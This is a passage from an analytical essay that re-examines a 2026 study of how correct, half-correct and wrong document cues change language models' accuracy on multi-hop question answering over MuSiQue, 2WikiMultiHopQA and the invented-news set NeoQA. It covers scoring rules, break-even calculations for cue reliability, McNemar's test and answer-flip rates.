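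Some such effect would arise even if the documents did not interact. Suppose a model finds a gold document at the beginning with probability *p*<sub>B</sub> and one in the middle with probability *p*<sub>M</sub>, independently, and having found both answers correctly with probability *s*. The accuracies with both documents at the beginning, *A*<sub>B</sub>, and both in the middle, *A*<sub>M</sub>, determine the accuracy with one in each:

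$$A_{BM}=s\,p_B\,p_M=\sqrt{(s\,p_B^2)(s\,p_M^2)}=\sqrt{A_B\,A_M}$$

This simple model, which is not part of the study, predicts 23.55% for Ministral. If the worse position alone set the score, it would be 18.67%. The actual score, 21.54%, falls between the two. Llama scores 28.47% on compositional questions, which is closer to the independent prediction of 29.29% than to the 24.83% it scores with both documents in the middle. Qwen2.5-32B scores 30.50% on MuSiQue, below the 32.00% for its weaker bucket. Zhang and colleagues called the weakest link a law in the January version of the study. In the version published at the ACL conference in July, they call it an effect and limit it to their setting of 18 documents and three buckets.

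On 2Wiki, the bucket matters less than the study's account suggests. With one gold document in the beginning bucket and the other in the middle bucket, Llama scored 33.67% on compositional questions when each document came first in its bucket, but 24.58% when each came last. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on inference questions even more, from 25.54% to 11.55%.

Much of the apparent advantage of placing evidence at the beginning may therefore come from Document 1, which this placement always includes in the Spread test. Wrong cues also caused their largest losses when the evidence was at the beginning. In that case, a wrong cue draws the model away from the document it would otherwise have used best.

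### Two controls

To measure accuracy without distractors, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only the gold documents. On MuSiQue, most scored between 37% and 45%, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.58%. On NeoQA, a multiple-choice set about invented news, all scored between 63% and 72%. Removing the distractors raised Llama's MuSiQue score from about 23% with eighteen documents to 40.45% with two. Even with perfect retrieval, the models failed on more than half of the MuSiQue questions, so the task is already hard for them before a wrong cue is added.

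The second control removed every document. MuSiQue accuracy dropped to between 0% and 1.77%. On NeoQA, most models chose "Unanswerable" every time and scored zero, while Qwen2.5-7B got 14.93% right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the supplied documents rather than on facts learned in training.

That is a reasonable conclusion about the replies, but the models may still remember something useful. The MuSiQue prompt restricts a model to the documents, so a model that follows it will decline when it has none, even if it knows the answer. Given all 18 documents, the same model might fill a gap in the evidence from memory.

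Newer models seem able to fill such gaps. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on both question sets, removing the evidence for one step at a time. The first column below gives the models' average accuracy with all the evidence, and the last gives the average share of correct answers lost after a removal.

| Question set | All evidence present | One piece removed | Correct answers lost |
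|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| 2Wiki | 88.6% | 74.5% | 17.0% |

Removing a similar amount of background text had almost no effect, so the drop in accuracy came from the missing evidence rather than from having less text. Even without that evidence, most correct answers stayed correct. Tao and colleagues list several ways a model could still answer correctly, including memory, a shorter route through the remaining text and clues in the wording. Trivedi and colleagues had filtered out such shortcuts for the models of 2021, but their filter evidently does not work for the models of 2026.

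If someone repeated the wrong-cue experiment on these newer models, many answers might stay correct even if the cue made the model miss a gold document. When Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and added complete false trails, removing a piece of evidence eliminated 94.4% of correct answers. Questions of that kind would give a cleaner measure of how much a wrong cue lowers a current model's accuracy.

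### How scoring affects the losses

Zhang and colleagues score MuSiQue by exact match, which requires the reply to be the same as the reference answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes the usual procedure: a program removes capitals, punctuation, articles and extra spaces, then compares what is left. A common alternative, F1, gives credit for shared words. With *P* as the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference and *R* as the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, the score is

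$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "Miller County" and the model replies "Miller County, Missouri", the exact match score is zero. The F1 score is 0.8, because precision is two thirds and recall is one.

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared exact match with human judgments and found that exact match severely underestimated language models' accuracy, mostly because the models had phrased correct answers differently. Looser rules can overestimate accuracy. The 2024 cue study accepted any reply that contained the reference answer, and *Beyond Compressing Everything* (2026) reports that this kind of rule can count a reply as correct even when the model mentions the right answer only to reject it.

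The strictness of exact match matters here because wrong cues change the length of the replies. On MuSiQue, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama's average reply grew from about 331 characters to 1,052. They take this as a sign of confusion, but the model may also have been explaining that the named documents did not contain the answer. Either way, a longer reply is more likely to break the required format or surround a correct answer with extra words, and exact match would then count it as wrong. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from the form of the answers.

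According to the study, softer scoring would raise its results by roughly 8 to 15 points. If the gain were the same with and without a wrong cue, the losses would not change. They would shrink most, by 7 points, if scores rose by 8 points without a cue and 15 with a wrong one. Qwen2.5-32B would then still lose about 12 points when the evidence is at the beginning. This is only a rough bound, because it assumes that the published range covers both conditions and this model. Llama's loss of 2.12 points on compositional questions is smaller than this 7-point uncertainty.

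Answer length may also contribute to the low scores on 2Wiki's inference questions. Ho and colleagues report that answers to these questions average 3.15 words, compared with 2.05 for compositional questions. A correct answer can be worded in more ways when the reference is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter" than when it is a single surname.

Exact match also scores a refusal to answer as zero, the same as an invented county. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the additional failures were of each kind, so Qwen2.5-32B's loss of 19 points could consist mainly of either. Someone relying on the system would know to look again after a refusal but might not notice a confident wrong answer.

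## Cues that are half right

A search system that picks two documents may well get one right and the other wrong. The Cross test, which puts the two gold documents in different buckets, includes half-correct cues like this. Suppose the gold documents are in the beginning and middle buckets. Each of the two half-correct cues names a different gold document, along with the same distractor from the tail bucket. The wholly wrong cue names two distractors from the tail.

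### What the averages hide

In their main charts for the Cross test, Zhang and colleagues combine these three cues into one average, labeled "unmatched". The January version of the study defines an unmatched cue as one that names no gold document, but two of the three cues do name one. According to the appendix, they used three cues "to average out the effects of partial correctness".

The supplementary tables separate half-correct cues from wrong ones for 2Wiki and for Qwen2.5-32B. The figures below are accuracies in percent when the gold documents are in the beginning and middle buckets. The last column is not in the study but is calculated from the two columns before it, counting the half-correct figure twice.

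| Model and questions | No cue | Correct cue | Half-correct cue | Wrong cue | Average of the three misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, MuSiQue | 30.50 | 46.67 | 35.83 | 14.00 | 28.55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 2Wiki compositional | 36.95 | 42.87 | 38.38 | 25.41 | 34.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2Wiki compositional | 28.47 | 37.62 | 33.11 | 26.51 | 30.91 |

A wrong cue made Qwen2.5-32B lose more than half of its correct answers, yet its average is only about 2 points below its score without a cue. Llama's average is 2.44 points above its score without a cue, so a reader who saw only the average would think that misleading cues helped it. If one of the gold documents were in the tail, Qwen2.5-32B's average would also be above its score without a cue, by 2 to 3 points, even though a wholly wrong cue lowers that score.

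The Spread test does not have this problem, because both of its misleading cues are wholly wrong. Since the Cross test's cues are less misleading, comparing the two tests' charts could make models seem better at resisting misleading cues when the evidence is split between buckets. For the five smaller models on MuSiQue, results for the three cues appear separately only in a graph.

### How much one right number helps

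Zhang and colleagues call this a graded effect: a half-correct cue still helps, while a completely wrong one does harm. Their tables give separate figures for 33 combinations of model, question type and placement. Half-correct cues did better than no cue in all 33, and the wrong cue did worse than no cue in 31. The exceptions were Llama and Qwen2.5-7B on inference questions with evidence in the middle and tail.

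The benefit varies a lot. In the table above, a half-correct cue gave Llama about half the gain of a correct one, but it gave Qwen2.5-14B only a quarter. The smallest gain was 0.36 points, for Qwen3-8B on compositional questions. A gain that small means little by itself, because reversing the two numbers in a cue can change accuracy by more. The effect is believable because the results agree across models, although the combinations are not independent because they reuse the same questions. Each figure also averages the two half-correct cues, so one could help while the other does harm.

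The first right number usually adds more than the second. For Qwen2.5-32B, going from no right numbers to one raised accuracy by 21.83 points, and going from one to two raised it by another 10.84. On compositional questions, the first right number added more than the second for all five smaller models at every placement.

This is odd for a task that requires both documents. Suppose that a model finds each gold document independently, and that naming a document raises the chance of finding it. With *C*, *H* and *W* as the accuracies under a correct, half-correct and wrong cue, the reasoning used earlier for split evidence gives

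$$H=\sqrt{C\,W}$$

This formula predicts 25.6% for Qwen2.5-32B under a half-correct cue, but the model scored 35.83%. It predicts 33.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 38.38%, and 31.6% for Llama, which scored 33.11%. A large difference between the two half-correct cues could push their average above the prediction, but to produce these scores, one of the two would have to work better than a fully correct cue.

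So the models probably do not find the two documents independently, and one may lead to the other. *BridgeRAG* (2026), which presents a method for finding the passages that a multi-hop question needs, points out that the second passage depends on what the first search found. Once the system has the first passage, it can look up the second instead of running an open-ended search. In the Lloyd Dane example, a cue that names only the page on Dane would lead the model to the word "Eldon", and it could then look for a page with that title. A cue that names only the page on Eldon would lead it straight to the text with the answer, and it might guess that the county given there is the right one.

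Refusals could also explain the pattern. A model that attends to two irrelevant documents may respond that the question is unanswerable, while one relevant document might be enough to keep it searching. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a count of refusals.

### When an unreliable cue is worth adding

Someone building a search system can't know whether a particular cue is right, but might know how often the system's choices are right. Suppose it names two documents, and each is gold with probability *p*, independently of the other. Expected accuracy is then

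$$E(p)=p^2C+2p(1-p)H+(1-p)^2W$$

The cue breaks even when this equals *N*, the accuracy without a cue. Zhang and colleagues do not make this calculation, and the results below are only as good as its assumptions. Rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

$$(C-2H+W)\,p^2+2(H-W)\,p+(W-N)=0$$

For Qwen2.5-14B with evidence in the beginning and middle, this is −8.48*p*² + 25.94*p* − 11.54 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is *p* ≈ 0.54. At that value, the cue would be fully correct 29% of the time, half-correct 50% of the time and wholly wrong 21% of the time. If the system did any worse, the model would be more accurate without the cue.

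For Llama on the same questions, the solution is about 0.15. A cue could be wholly wrong 72% of the time and still do Llama no harm on average. The other placements give these break-even points:

| Gold documents in | Llama-3.1-8B, 2Wiki compositional | Qwen2.5-14B, 2Wiki compositional | Qwen2.5-32B, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| beginning and middle | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| beginning and tail | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
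| middle and tail | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

A cue that named two of the 18 documents at random would include any given gold document 11% of the time. Llama therefore needs a search system only slightly better than chance, and with evidence in the middle and tail it would not need to beat chance at all. When there is evidence at the beginning, Qwen2.5-14B needs a search system that is right about half the time.

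With evidence in the beginning and middle, Qwen2.5-32B loses more from a wrong cue than Qwen2.5-14B, but it also gains more from a correct cue (16.17 points compared with 5.92), so its break-even point is lower. The loss from a wrong cue is therefore not enough to decide whether to give a model cues.

In practice the break-even points are probably higher, for two reasons. First, the calculation assumes that both gold documents are in the prompt even when the cue misses them, as they always are in the experiment. If the search system failed to retrieve one, even a model that ignored the cue could not find it. Second, the wrong document numbers in the experiment were chosen by position, regardless of content. A ranking program's mistakes would more often be hard distractors, which may be more difficult for a model to dismiss.

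The calculation also assumes that the system's mistakes are unrelated to how difficult a question is for the model. They may well be related, since a question with misleading wording could confuse both. The published averages do not show how a cue affects the model on such questions.

### Mistakes that come together

The two choices may not be independent either, which matters because wholly wrong cues cause most of the loss in accuracy. If the two named documents were always both right or both wrong, no cue would be half-correct, and the break-even point for Qwen2.5-14B, with evidence in the beginning and middle, would rise from 0.54 to 0.66. If the system got both right as rarely as possible for a given *p*, the break-even point would fall to 0.44. For Llama, the range is only 0.15 to 0.18, because wrong cues hardly affect it.

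When a question needs two passages, a search program can often find only one of them. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, tested the search program ColBERTv2 on HotpotQA, whose questions have two gold passages each. On average, its top two results contained 64.7% of the gold passages. They contained both passages for 33.3% of questions, which implies exactly one for 62.8% and neither for 3.9%. If the program had found each passage independently with a probability of 64.7%, it would have found both for 41.9% of questions.

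A program would produce the same figures if it found one passage 94% of the time and the other 35% of the time. This fits what *Read the Route* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) says about search programs that compare each passage with the whole question. For "Where did the author of Princeps Pastorum die?", such a program finds the passage on *Princeps Pastorum* but rarely the biography of Pope John XXIII, whom the question never names.

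This kind of lopsided search works fairly well for producing cues. With ColBERTv2's frequencies and the accuracies from the first table, Qwen2.5-14B would score about 39.4%, compared with 38.6% if the mistakes were independent and 36.95% without a cue. The exact scores mean little because the example combines two sets of questions, but it shows that a system could often miss the second document and still produce useful cues, as long as it almost always finds the first.

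A program that searches in steps might instead tend to get both passages wrong together, because a wrong first passage leads it to search for the wrong thing next. Such a program may be right more often overall, as *BridgeRAG* is designed to be, but its mistakes would produce more of the wholly wrong cues that lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B the most.

### Naming the first link or the second

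If a system can reliably identify only one document in a chain, it would help to know which of the two matters more. There are reasonable arguments for both. Zhang and colleagues argue that a chain breaks if the model misses its first document, which would make that document the more useful one to name.

Liu and colleagues provide indirect support for this. They tested Qwen3-4B on 304 two-hop MuSiQue questions, each with two gold passages and four distractors. The model answered 40.1% correctly when the question only described the linking person or thing. Giving the name, which completes the first step for the model, raised accuracy by 22.4 points to 62.5%. They then disabled eight attention heads that connect descriptions to names. Accuracy fell by 20.4 points when the question gave only a description but by 8.9 when it gave the name, so working out the link seems to be a distinct part of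 the task.

A cue does less than this, because it only gives the location of the name, which the model still has to read. The first document is often easier to find, since it shares words with the question. If a model finds that document anyway, a cue naming it adds little, and naming the second would help more. Search programs do have trouble with the second link. In *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA*, Bacellar (2026) found that a standard program ranked the last passage of the chain in its top five results for only 51.7% of 2Wiki questions. But a language model reading 18 documents may not have this weakness, because it can go back to the documents after working out the link.

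The 2026 cue study, as published, cannot answer this question because it defines the two half-correct cues by bucket rather than by link. One names the gold document in the earlier bucket and the other names the one in the later bucket, so any difference in their effects could come from position.

The order of the documents in MuSiQue doesn't reliably match the order of the links in the chain either, because MuSiQue shuffles its paragraphs. Bacellar corrected an earlier version of his paper that had treated the last gold paragraph in MuSiQue's order as the final link, when it was the final link for only 45% of his test questions. If Zhang and colleagues filled their buckets in that order, the gold document in the earlier bucket would be the first link only about half the time.

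2Wiki is more promising because it lists supporting facts in the order of the reasoning chain. Bacellar found that the last fact listed leads to the passage with the answer for 253 of 254 compositional and inference questions. But the 2Wiki table in the cue study averages the results for the two half-correct cues, so the table can't be used to compare them. Since the code and data are public, other researchers could run each question twice, swapping the two gold documents between buckets and naming one link at a time. That would separate the effect of the link from the effect of its position.

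## Unchanged accuracy on invented news, and whether it shows filtering

All the losses described so far come from questions about Wikipedia articles. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news, and found that wrong cues left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly. In January they wrote that models had "successfully filtered" the misleading cues, but when they published the study in July, they called such tasks "more resilient". The later wording describes the scores, which can't show on their own whether the models filtered out the cues internally.

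### How GPT-4o invented the news

Tests based on real news become less useful as newer models learn about the events in training. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo answered older news-quiz questions from memory more accurately than recent ones, so they had GPT-4o invent news instead.

The set has 15 timelines, each with ten events in order. For every event, GPT-4o wrote an outline of 20 to 30 sentences with one detail each, and updated a file on the invented people, places and organisations involved. It then wrote twelve articles per event, in styles ranging from objective to sensational, each covering part of the outline. GPT-4o wrote the questions from particular outline sentences, so the researchers know which articles contain the facts needed to answer each question.

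To keep real events out, Glockner and colleagues checked the invented names against Wikipedia. GPT-4o could still have retold a real story under new names, so they also had it propose several mutually exclusive next events and picked one at random. As a result, the date when the invented Viroscope health app entered its test phase does not appear in any earlier training text, so a model has to find it in the articles.

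Each question has seven options: the right answer, five wrong ones and "Unanswerable". Glockner and colleagues dropped 1,122 questions, or 42.5%, because GPT-4o could not answer them from the sentences it had used to write them. When people checked 350 examples, the majority vote matched the intended answer 94% of the time. For the cue study, Zhang and colleagues used 402 questions that need exactly two articles, and added 16 distractors from the same timeline to each.

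A model can't have memorized answers about invented events, but it can still guess well. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo some of the questions with four answer options but without the articles. It got 24.4% of the time-span questions right, which is about chance, but 53.6% of the multi-hop questions. They found no obvious giveaways in the wording and suspect that a language model assigns a higher probability to the right option because a similar model wrote it.

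Qwen2.5-7B seems to benefit in the same way. Without articles, it chose "Unanswerable" for 61.44% of the 402 questions. It got 60 of the other 155 or so right, about 39%, compared with 17% for a random choice among six options. A model that misses the evidence because of a wrong cue can therefore still guess some NeoQA answers correctly. Guessing hardly helps on MuSiQue, because the model has to produce the exact answer.

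### Accuracy under wrong cues

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B in the Spread test, where both gold documents are in the same bucket. The figures are percentages, averaged over five placements of the evidence.

| Condition | Evidence at the beginning | Evidence in the middle | Evidence in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 51.39 | 51.04 | 53.18 |
| Correct cue | 55.37 | 51.49 | 54.98 |
| Wrong cue | 51.77 | 52.79 | 55.77 |
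| Change under a wrong cue | +0.38 | +1.75 | +2.59 |

On 2Wiki's inference questions, the same model lost hardly any accuracy because it answered so few correctly to begin with. It answered about half of the news questions correctly, so a low starting accuracy doesn't explain the result here.

If the model had used the document numbers, correct cues should have worked better than wrong ones wherever the evidence was placed. They did when it was at the beginning, by 3.60 points, but wrong cues did better when it was in the middle or the tail, by 1.30 and 0.79 points. These differences are small and could be chance, but they suggest that the numbers had little effect in the middle and the tail, and that any improvement there came from having a cue at all. Any cue might make the model less willing to choose "Unanswerable", as may have happened with Llama on 2Wiki. Every question in this set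 has an answer, so choosing that option less often can only raise the score. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models chose it in these runs.

### What filtering would require

To filter a wrong cue, a model must connect the cue with the documents it names and then, because those documents don't help, give the cue less influence than a correct one. Accuracy could also stay unchanged for several other reasons.

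The model may never have connected the cue to any document. If the news prompts, like the published templates, had no document numbers, the model had to count articles to find "Document 10", and models are imprecise about positions in the middle of a list. The table fits this explanation fairly well, because correct cues helped most when the evidence was at the beginning, where counting is easiest. With the evidence at the beginning, every wrong cue named documents from the seventh onwards, which would have been hard to find.

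There is also evidence that the cues had some effect. With a correct cue, the model's attention shifted towards the first two articles, and Zhang and colleagues write that half-correct cues did better than wholly wrong ones on NeoQA too. A cue might therefore take effect when it names an early article and fail when it names a later one. The wrong-cue averages for the middle and the tail combine both kinds of cue, so they could hide a loss of accuracy from cues that point to the beginning.

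Other instructions in the prompt may also have outweighed the cue. For each model, Zhang and colleagues chose whichever of two templates worked better with only the gold documents. The template for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B includes an instruction to "Carefully read all the news articles" and to compare them with the question. A model that followed this instruction would read everything regardless of the cue, which would protect it from wrong cues but also make correct cues less useful. A model that filters should still benefit from correct cues. The MuSiQue prompt has no such instruction.

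The cue may also have shifted some of the model's attention to the wrong articles while leaving enough on the gold articles for it to answer correctly. For some questions, the model might not even need both gold articles. For example, one question asks which process confirmed that the Viroscope app met data protection standards, according to the person who expressed regret over delays in Norhaven. One gold article identifies that person as Dr. Elara Tovrin, and the other states that an outside firm carried out a security audit. A model that read only the article on the audit could still choose the right option without knowing who had expressed regret.

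Glockner and colleagues found that models often give the expected answer without having all the evidence for it. When the researchers removed the articles that identified the linking person or thing, the correct choice became "Unanswerable". In 70% to 91% of the cases where a model didn't choose it, the model gave the answer that would have been right with those articles included. A correct answer on NeoQA is therefore weak evidence that the model used both gold documents, with or without a cue.

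### Gains and losses that cancel

Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a model answers 201 of the 402 questions correctly without a cue, and a wrong cue makes it get 40 of those wrong and 40 others right. It still has 201 correct answers, but about a fifth of the results (80 of 402) have changed, and the model was not robust on the 40 questions it newly got wrong.

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) expresses this as an identity, in which *B* is the share of questions that change from wrong to right and *H* the share that change from right to wrong:

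$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{with cue}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{without cue}}=B-H$$

In the example, *B* and *H* are both 9.95%. Neither includes changes from one wrong option to another, so the number of changed answers may be even higher.

On NeoQA, a wrong cue could plausibly make the model get some questions wrong by drawing it away from the evidence, and get others right by making it less likely to choose "Unanswerable". If these effects were about equal, the table would still show unchanged accuracy.

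Adding irrelevant text to a prompt often raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others, and these changes cancel out in the overall score. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight models on exam and trivia questions. They asked each question 20 times on its own and 20 times with about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of it. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, did not change. But its success rate on individual questions moved up or down by 4.3 points on average, after they subtracted the amount expected from random variation. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, it fell by 19.7 points.

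The affected questions differed from model to model. Answers were somewhat more likely to change when a model was already unsure, but its uncertainty did not predict whether they would get better or worse. Unlike meaningless words, a wrong cue is an instruction, so its effects may be larger or smaller. Still, because meaningless words can help and harm a model's answers equally, unchanged accuracy under a wrong cue is poor evidence that the cue had no effect.

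### McNemar's test

In 1947, McNemar proposed a statistical test for comparing two conditions on the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to detect whether a change to a language model has made it less accurate. The test works equally well for a change to the prompt.

The test uses only the questions whose result changes. Let *b* be the number that the model gets right without the cue and wrong with it, and *c* the number that change from wrong to right. If the cue has no overall effect, each change is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's statistic measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

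$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. For small counts, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is more accurate. The examples below are invented but use the news set's 402 questions.

| Answers lost | Answers gained | Change in accuracy | Statistic | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
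| 45 | 35 | −2.5 points | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 2 | −2.5 points | 7.14 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 30 | −5.0 points | 5.00 | 0.03 |

Accuracy falls by the same amount in the second and third rows, but only the fall in the third is hard to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues published averages without *b* and *c*, which are needed to tell such cases apart. They report McNemar's test for correct cues but not for wrong ones.

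Even if they had run the test for wrong cues, finding no significant change would not have shown filtering. The test only compares the number of losses with the number of gains. Forty of each gives the same result as one of each, although the cue may have disrupted a fifth of the answers in the first case and almost none in the second. The two counts would be more informative than the test.

### How much 402 questions can show

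The 402 questions are a sample of all the questions that could be asked about such news, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times0.48}{402}}\approx 2.5\text{ percentage points}$$

About 95% of sample estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so an accuracy of 52% has a margin of error of roughly 5 points.

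The margin for a change in accuracy is different, because the model answers the same questions in both conditions. An easy question is likely to be right both times and adds no uncertainty to the comparison. Kübler and colleagues show that if there is no true difference, the standard error depends on the share of results that flip, *f*:

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

The standard error for the news set is 1.1 points with 5% flipping and 2.2 points with 20%. Qwen2.5-7B's largest change under a wrong cue, a gain of 2.59 points in the tail, would be more than two standard errors at 5% flipping but only slightly more than one at 20%. Judging whether the gain was real therefore requires the flip rate.

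The true error may be smaller than this estimate, because the published figures average over several placements, which removes some of the random variation. But it could also be larger, because the 402 questions come from at most 15 timelines and share many articles. If a model has trouble with one storyline, it may get several related questions wrong, so the questions would provide less information than 402 unrelated ones.

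The data still rule out a large loss. If a fifth of the results flipped, the plausible change with evidence at the beginning would range from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 5. The worst plausible losses would be about 3 points in the middle and 2 in the tail. However, Qwen2.5-7B was never very vulnerable. Wholly wrong cues in the Cross test lowered its accuracy on 2Wiki's compositional questions by 1.57 to 3.17 points. Those losses were 7% to 16% of its correct answers, and the same proportion on NeoQA would be about 4 to 8 points. So the model was probably less affected on the news questions, but the difference is not as clear as the word "filtered" suggests.

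Qwen2.5-14B lost about a third of its correct answers on some Wikipedia questions. A loss that large would be obvious even with NeoQA's 402 questions, but Zhang and colleagues saw no such drop there, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets.

### Measurements that would show filtering

The possible causes lead to different predictions about things other than accuracy. The predictions below are inferences, not results from the study.

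| Cause of unchanged accuracy | Attention to the documents a wrong cue names | Number of answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| The cue never attached to a document | does not rise | about as many as when the same prompt is run twice |
| The cue diverted the model, but it still had enough evidence | rises as much as under a correct cue | slightly more |
| Gains and losses cancelled | rises, at least on the questions lost | many more, in both directions |
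| Filtering | rises less than under a correct cue, or falls again during the reply | about as many, although correct cues still help |

The easiest test would be to count the changed answers. The count needs a baseline, because answers sometimes change for reasons unrelated to the prompt. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with identical settings, 1.3% of its results flipped, even though the model always chose the most probable token. Different hardware or software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The cause is rounding error in the model's arithmetic. On 402 questions, these rates would give 5 to 11 flips. Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of graphics card, so some of their flips may have this cause. *Labels, Sources and Routes* controls for this by running the unchanged prompt a second time and comparing the flips.

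Kübler and colleagues advise against using the flip rate to judge whether a model has got worse, since flips also occur when nothing is wrong. That is sensible for measuring harm, but we need to count flips beyond the baseline to find out whether a cue influenced the model at all.

Researchers could measure attention with the method Zhang and colleagues used for correct cues on the same question set. The attention maps would have to include wrong cues and questions the model got wrong. They should also cover the whole reply, because the news prompts ask for the answer on the last line. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 243 tokens per question even with its thinking mode switched off. A model that checked the named articles and then dismissed them would probably do so in that text, long after the first token.

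The replies might contain direct evidence of filtering, such as a remark that the two named articles do not mention Norhaven. But a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a case in which Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked whether one place lies south of another. It answered wrongly in seven out of ten attempts, and each time its reasoning was correct until the final step. A remark rejecting the cue would therefore be some evidence of filtering but not proof, and a reply that never mentions the cue could still have been influenced by it.

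A stricter test would use only questions on which the cue is known to work, meaning that a correct cue turns a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers would then give a wrong cue on the same questions, with the evidence placed where the model finds it without help. If the answers stayed right, the explanation that the cue never attached would be much less likely. Selection and measurement would need separate runs, because otherwise some questions would be selected only because their answers changed by chance. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang split their samples in this way when they measured the worst-affected questions. The Spread test already produces 60 answers to each news question, which is enough to split between the two steps.

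## Which features of the task explain the difference

Wrong cues reduced Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers by about a third on some of MuSiQue's Wikipedia questions but had no visible effect on its answers to NeoQA's questions about invented news. The two datasets differ in at least eight ways that could explain this, and Zhang and colleagues varied only one of them, the distractors, on its own.

| Feature | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
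|---|---|---|
| Origin of the text | Wikipedia | news articles by GPT-4o |
| Structure of the questions | chained | some parallel, some chained |
| Distractors | paragraphs that resemble the gold ones | articles from the same invented storyline |
| Answer format | a short written answer | one of seven options, including "Unanswerable" |
| Scoring | exact match | number of the right option |
| Labels on the documents | "Document 1", "Document 2" and so on | none in the published templates |
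| Is there an answer? | the prompt describes the documents as covering it | the prompt leaves this open |
| Order of the prompt | cue, question, documents | articles, question, options (the templates don't show the cue) |

### Text written by GPT-4o

In January, Zhang, Meng and Collier attributed the difference to the origin of the text. They suggested that the "structural patterns" of GPT-4o's articles match the expectations that models form in training, so a model can find the right facts even when a cue directs it elsewhere. The work they cited describes a way of reorganizing documents before a model answers from them, and does not test how models treat text that another model wrote.

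There is some evidence that models favor such text in answer options. Glockner and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 Turbo guessed so many multi-hop answers without the articles because GPT-4o had written the options. But recognizing a likely option is a different task from finding a fact in one of 18 articles. Adding 16 distractors in GPT-4o's style to the gold articles lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the news questions from 68.91% to between 51% and 53%. The drop should have been small if that style made facts easy to find.

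Another possibility is that irrelevant text distracts models less when a model wrote it. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) compared irrelevant passages written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with irrelevant Wikipedia passages from a search program, measuring how likely each was to make Llama-3.1-8B answer when it should have declined. The search program's top passage, after a second ranking, was the most distracting, or tied for most distracting, on 52.0% of questions. Claude's passages on a related topic, the closest match to NeoQA's distractors, were the most distracting on only 12.4%.

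A wrong cue on NeoQA may therefore name articles that a model can easily reject. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, though, because the search program chose passages that resembled the question. Claude also wrote passages that mention a wrong answer to deny it, and those were the most distracting on 27.2% of questions, so a passage's content seems to matter at least as much as its author.

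The difference between real and invented facts should have had the opposite effect. A model that misses the page on Eldon might still remember that the town is in Miller County, but it can't remember anything about the invented Viroscope app. Memory should therefore help with the Wikipedia questions, yet those are the ones where accuracy fell.

Researchers could test the January explanation directly by using GPT-4o to rewrite MuSiQue's paragraphs without changing the facts, then repeating the wrong-cue runs. If the style of the text protects a model from wrong cues, the accuracy losses should shrink.

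### Chained and parallel questions

By April, Zhang and colleagues had changed their explanation and attributed the difference to the structure of the questions, an account they kept in the published abstract. They describe tasks about people and places, which have "vertical" chains, as vulnerable to misleading cues, and tasks about events, which have "horizontal" evidence, as more resilient.

The reasoning is that missing an early step in a chained question makes the later steps harder. If a wrong cue makes a model miss the page on Lloyd Dane, the model lacks the name of the town to look up next, so the page on Eldon is of little use. In a parallel question, a model that misses one date can still find the other.

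But one date isn't enough to work out a time span. The probability of finding both documents is

$$P(\text{both})=P(\text{first})\times P(\text{second}\mid\text{first})$$

In a parallel question, the last term is the probability of finding the second document. If a wrong cue lowers both factors from 0.8 to 0.6, the probability of finding both documents falls from 64% to 36%, whether the question is chained or parallel. The dependence between the steps matters only after the model has missed the first document, when it already lacks evidence it needs for either kind of question. A chained question could even be less vulnerable, because its first document names the subject of the second. The unexpectedly good results with half-correct cues suggest that this helps.

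A stronger version of the argument, inferred here rather than made in the study, is based on the wording of the question. The question about the Viroscope app mentions both the test phase and the report, so a model can match words in the question with both gold articles. The Dane question doesn't mention Eldon, so no word in it points to the second document, and a wrong cue may have more influence over which documents the model attends to. Some independent evidence suggests that models work through chains in order. Huang and colleagues found that several of the models they tested did best when the documents followed the order of the reasoning.

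### Chains in the news questions

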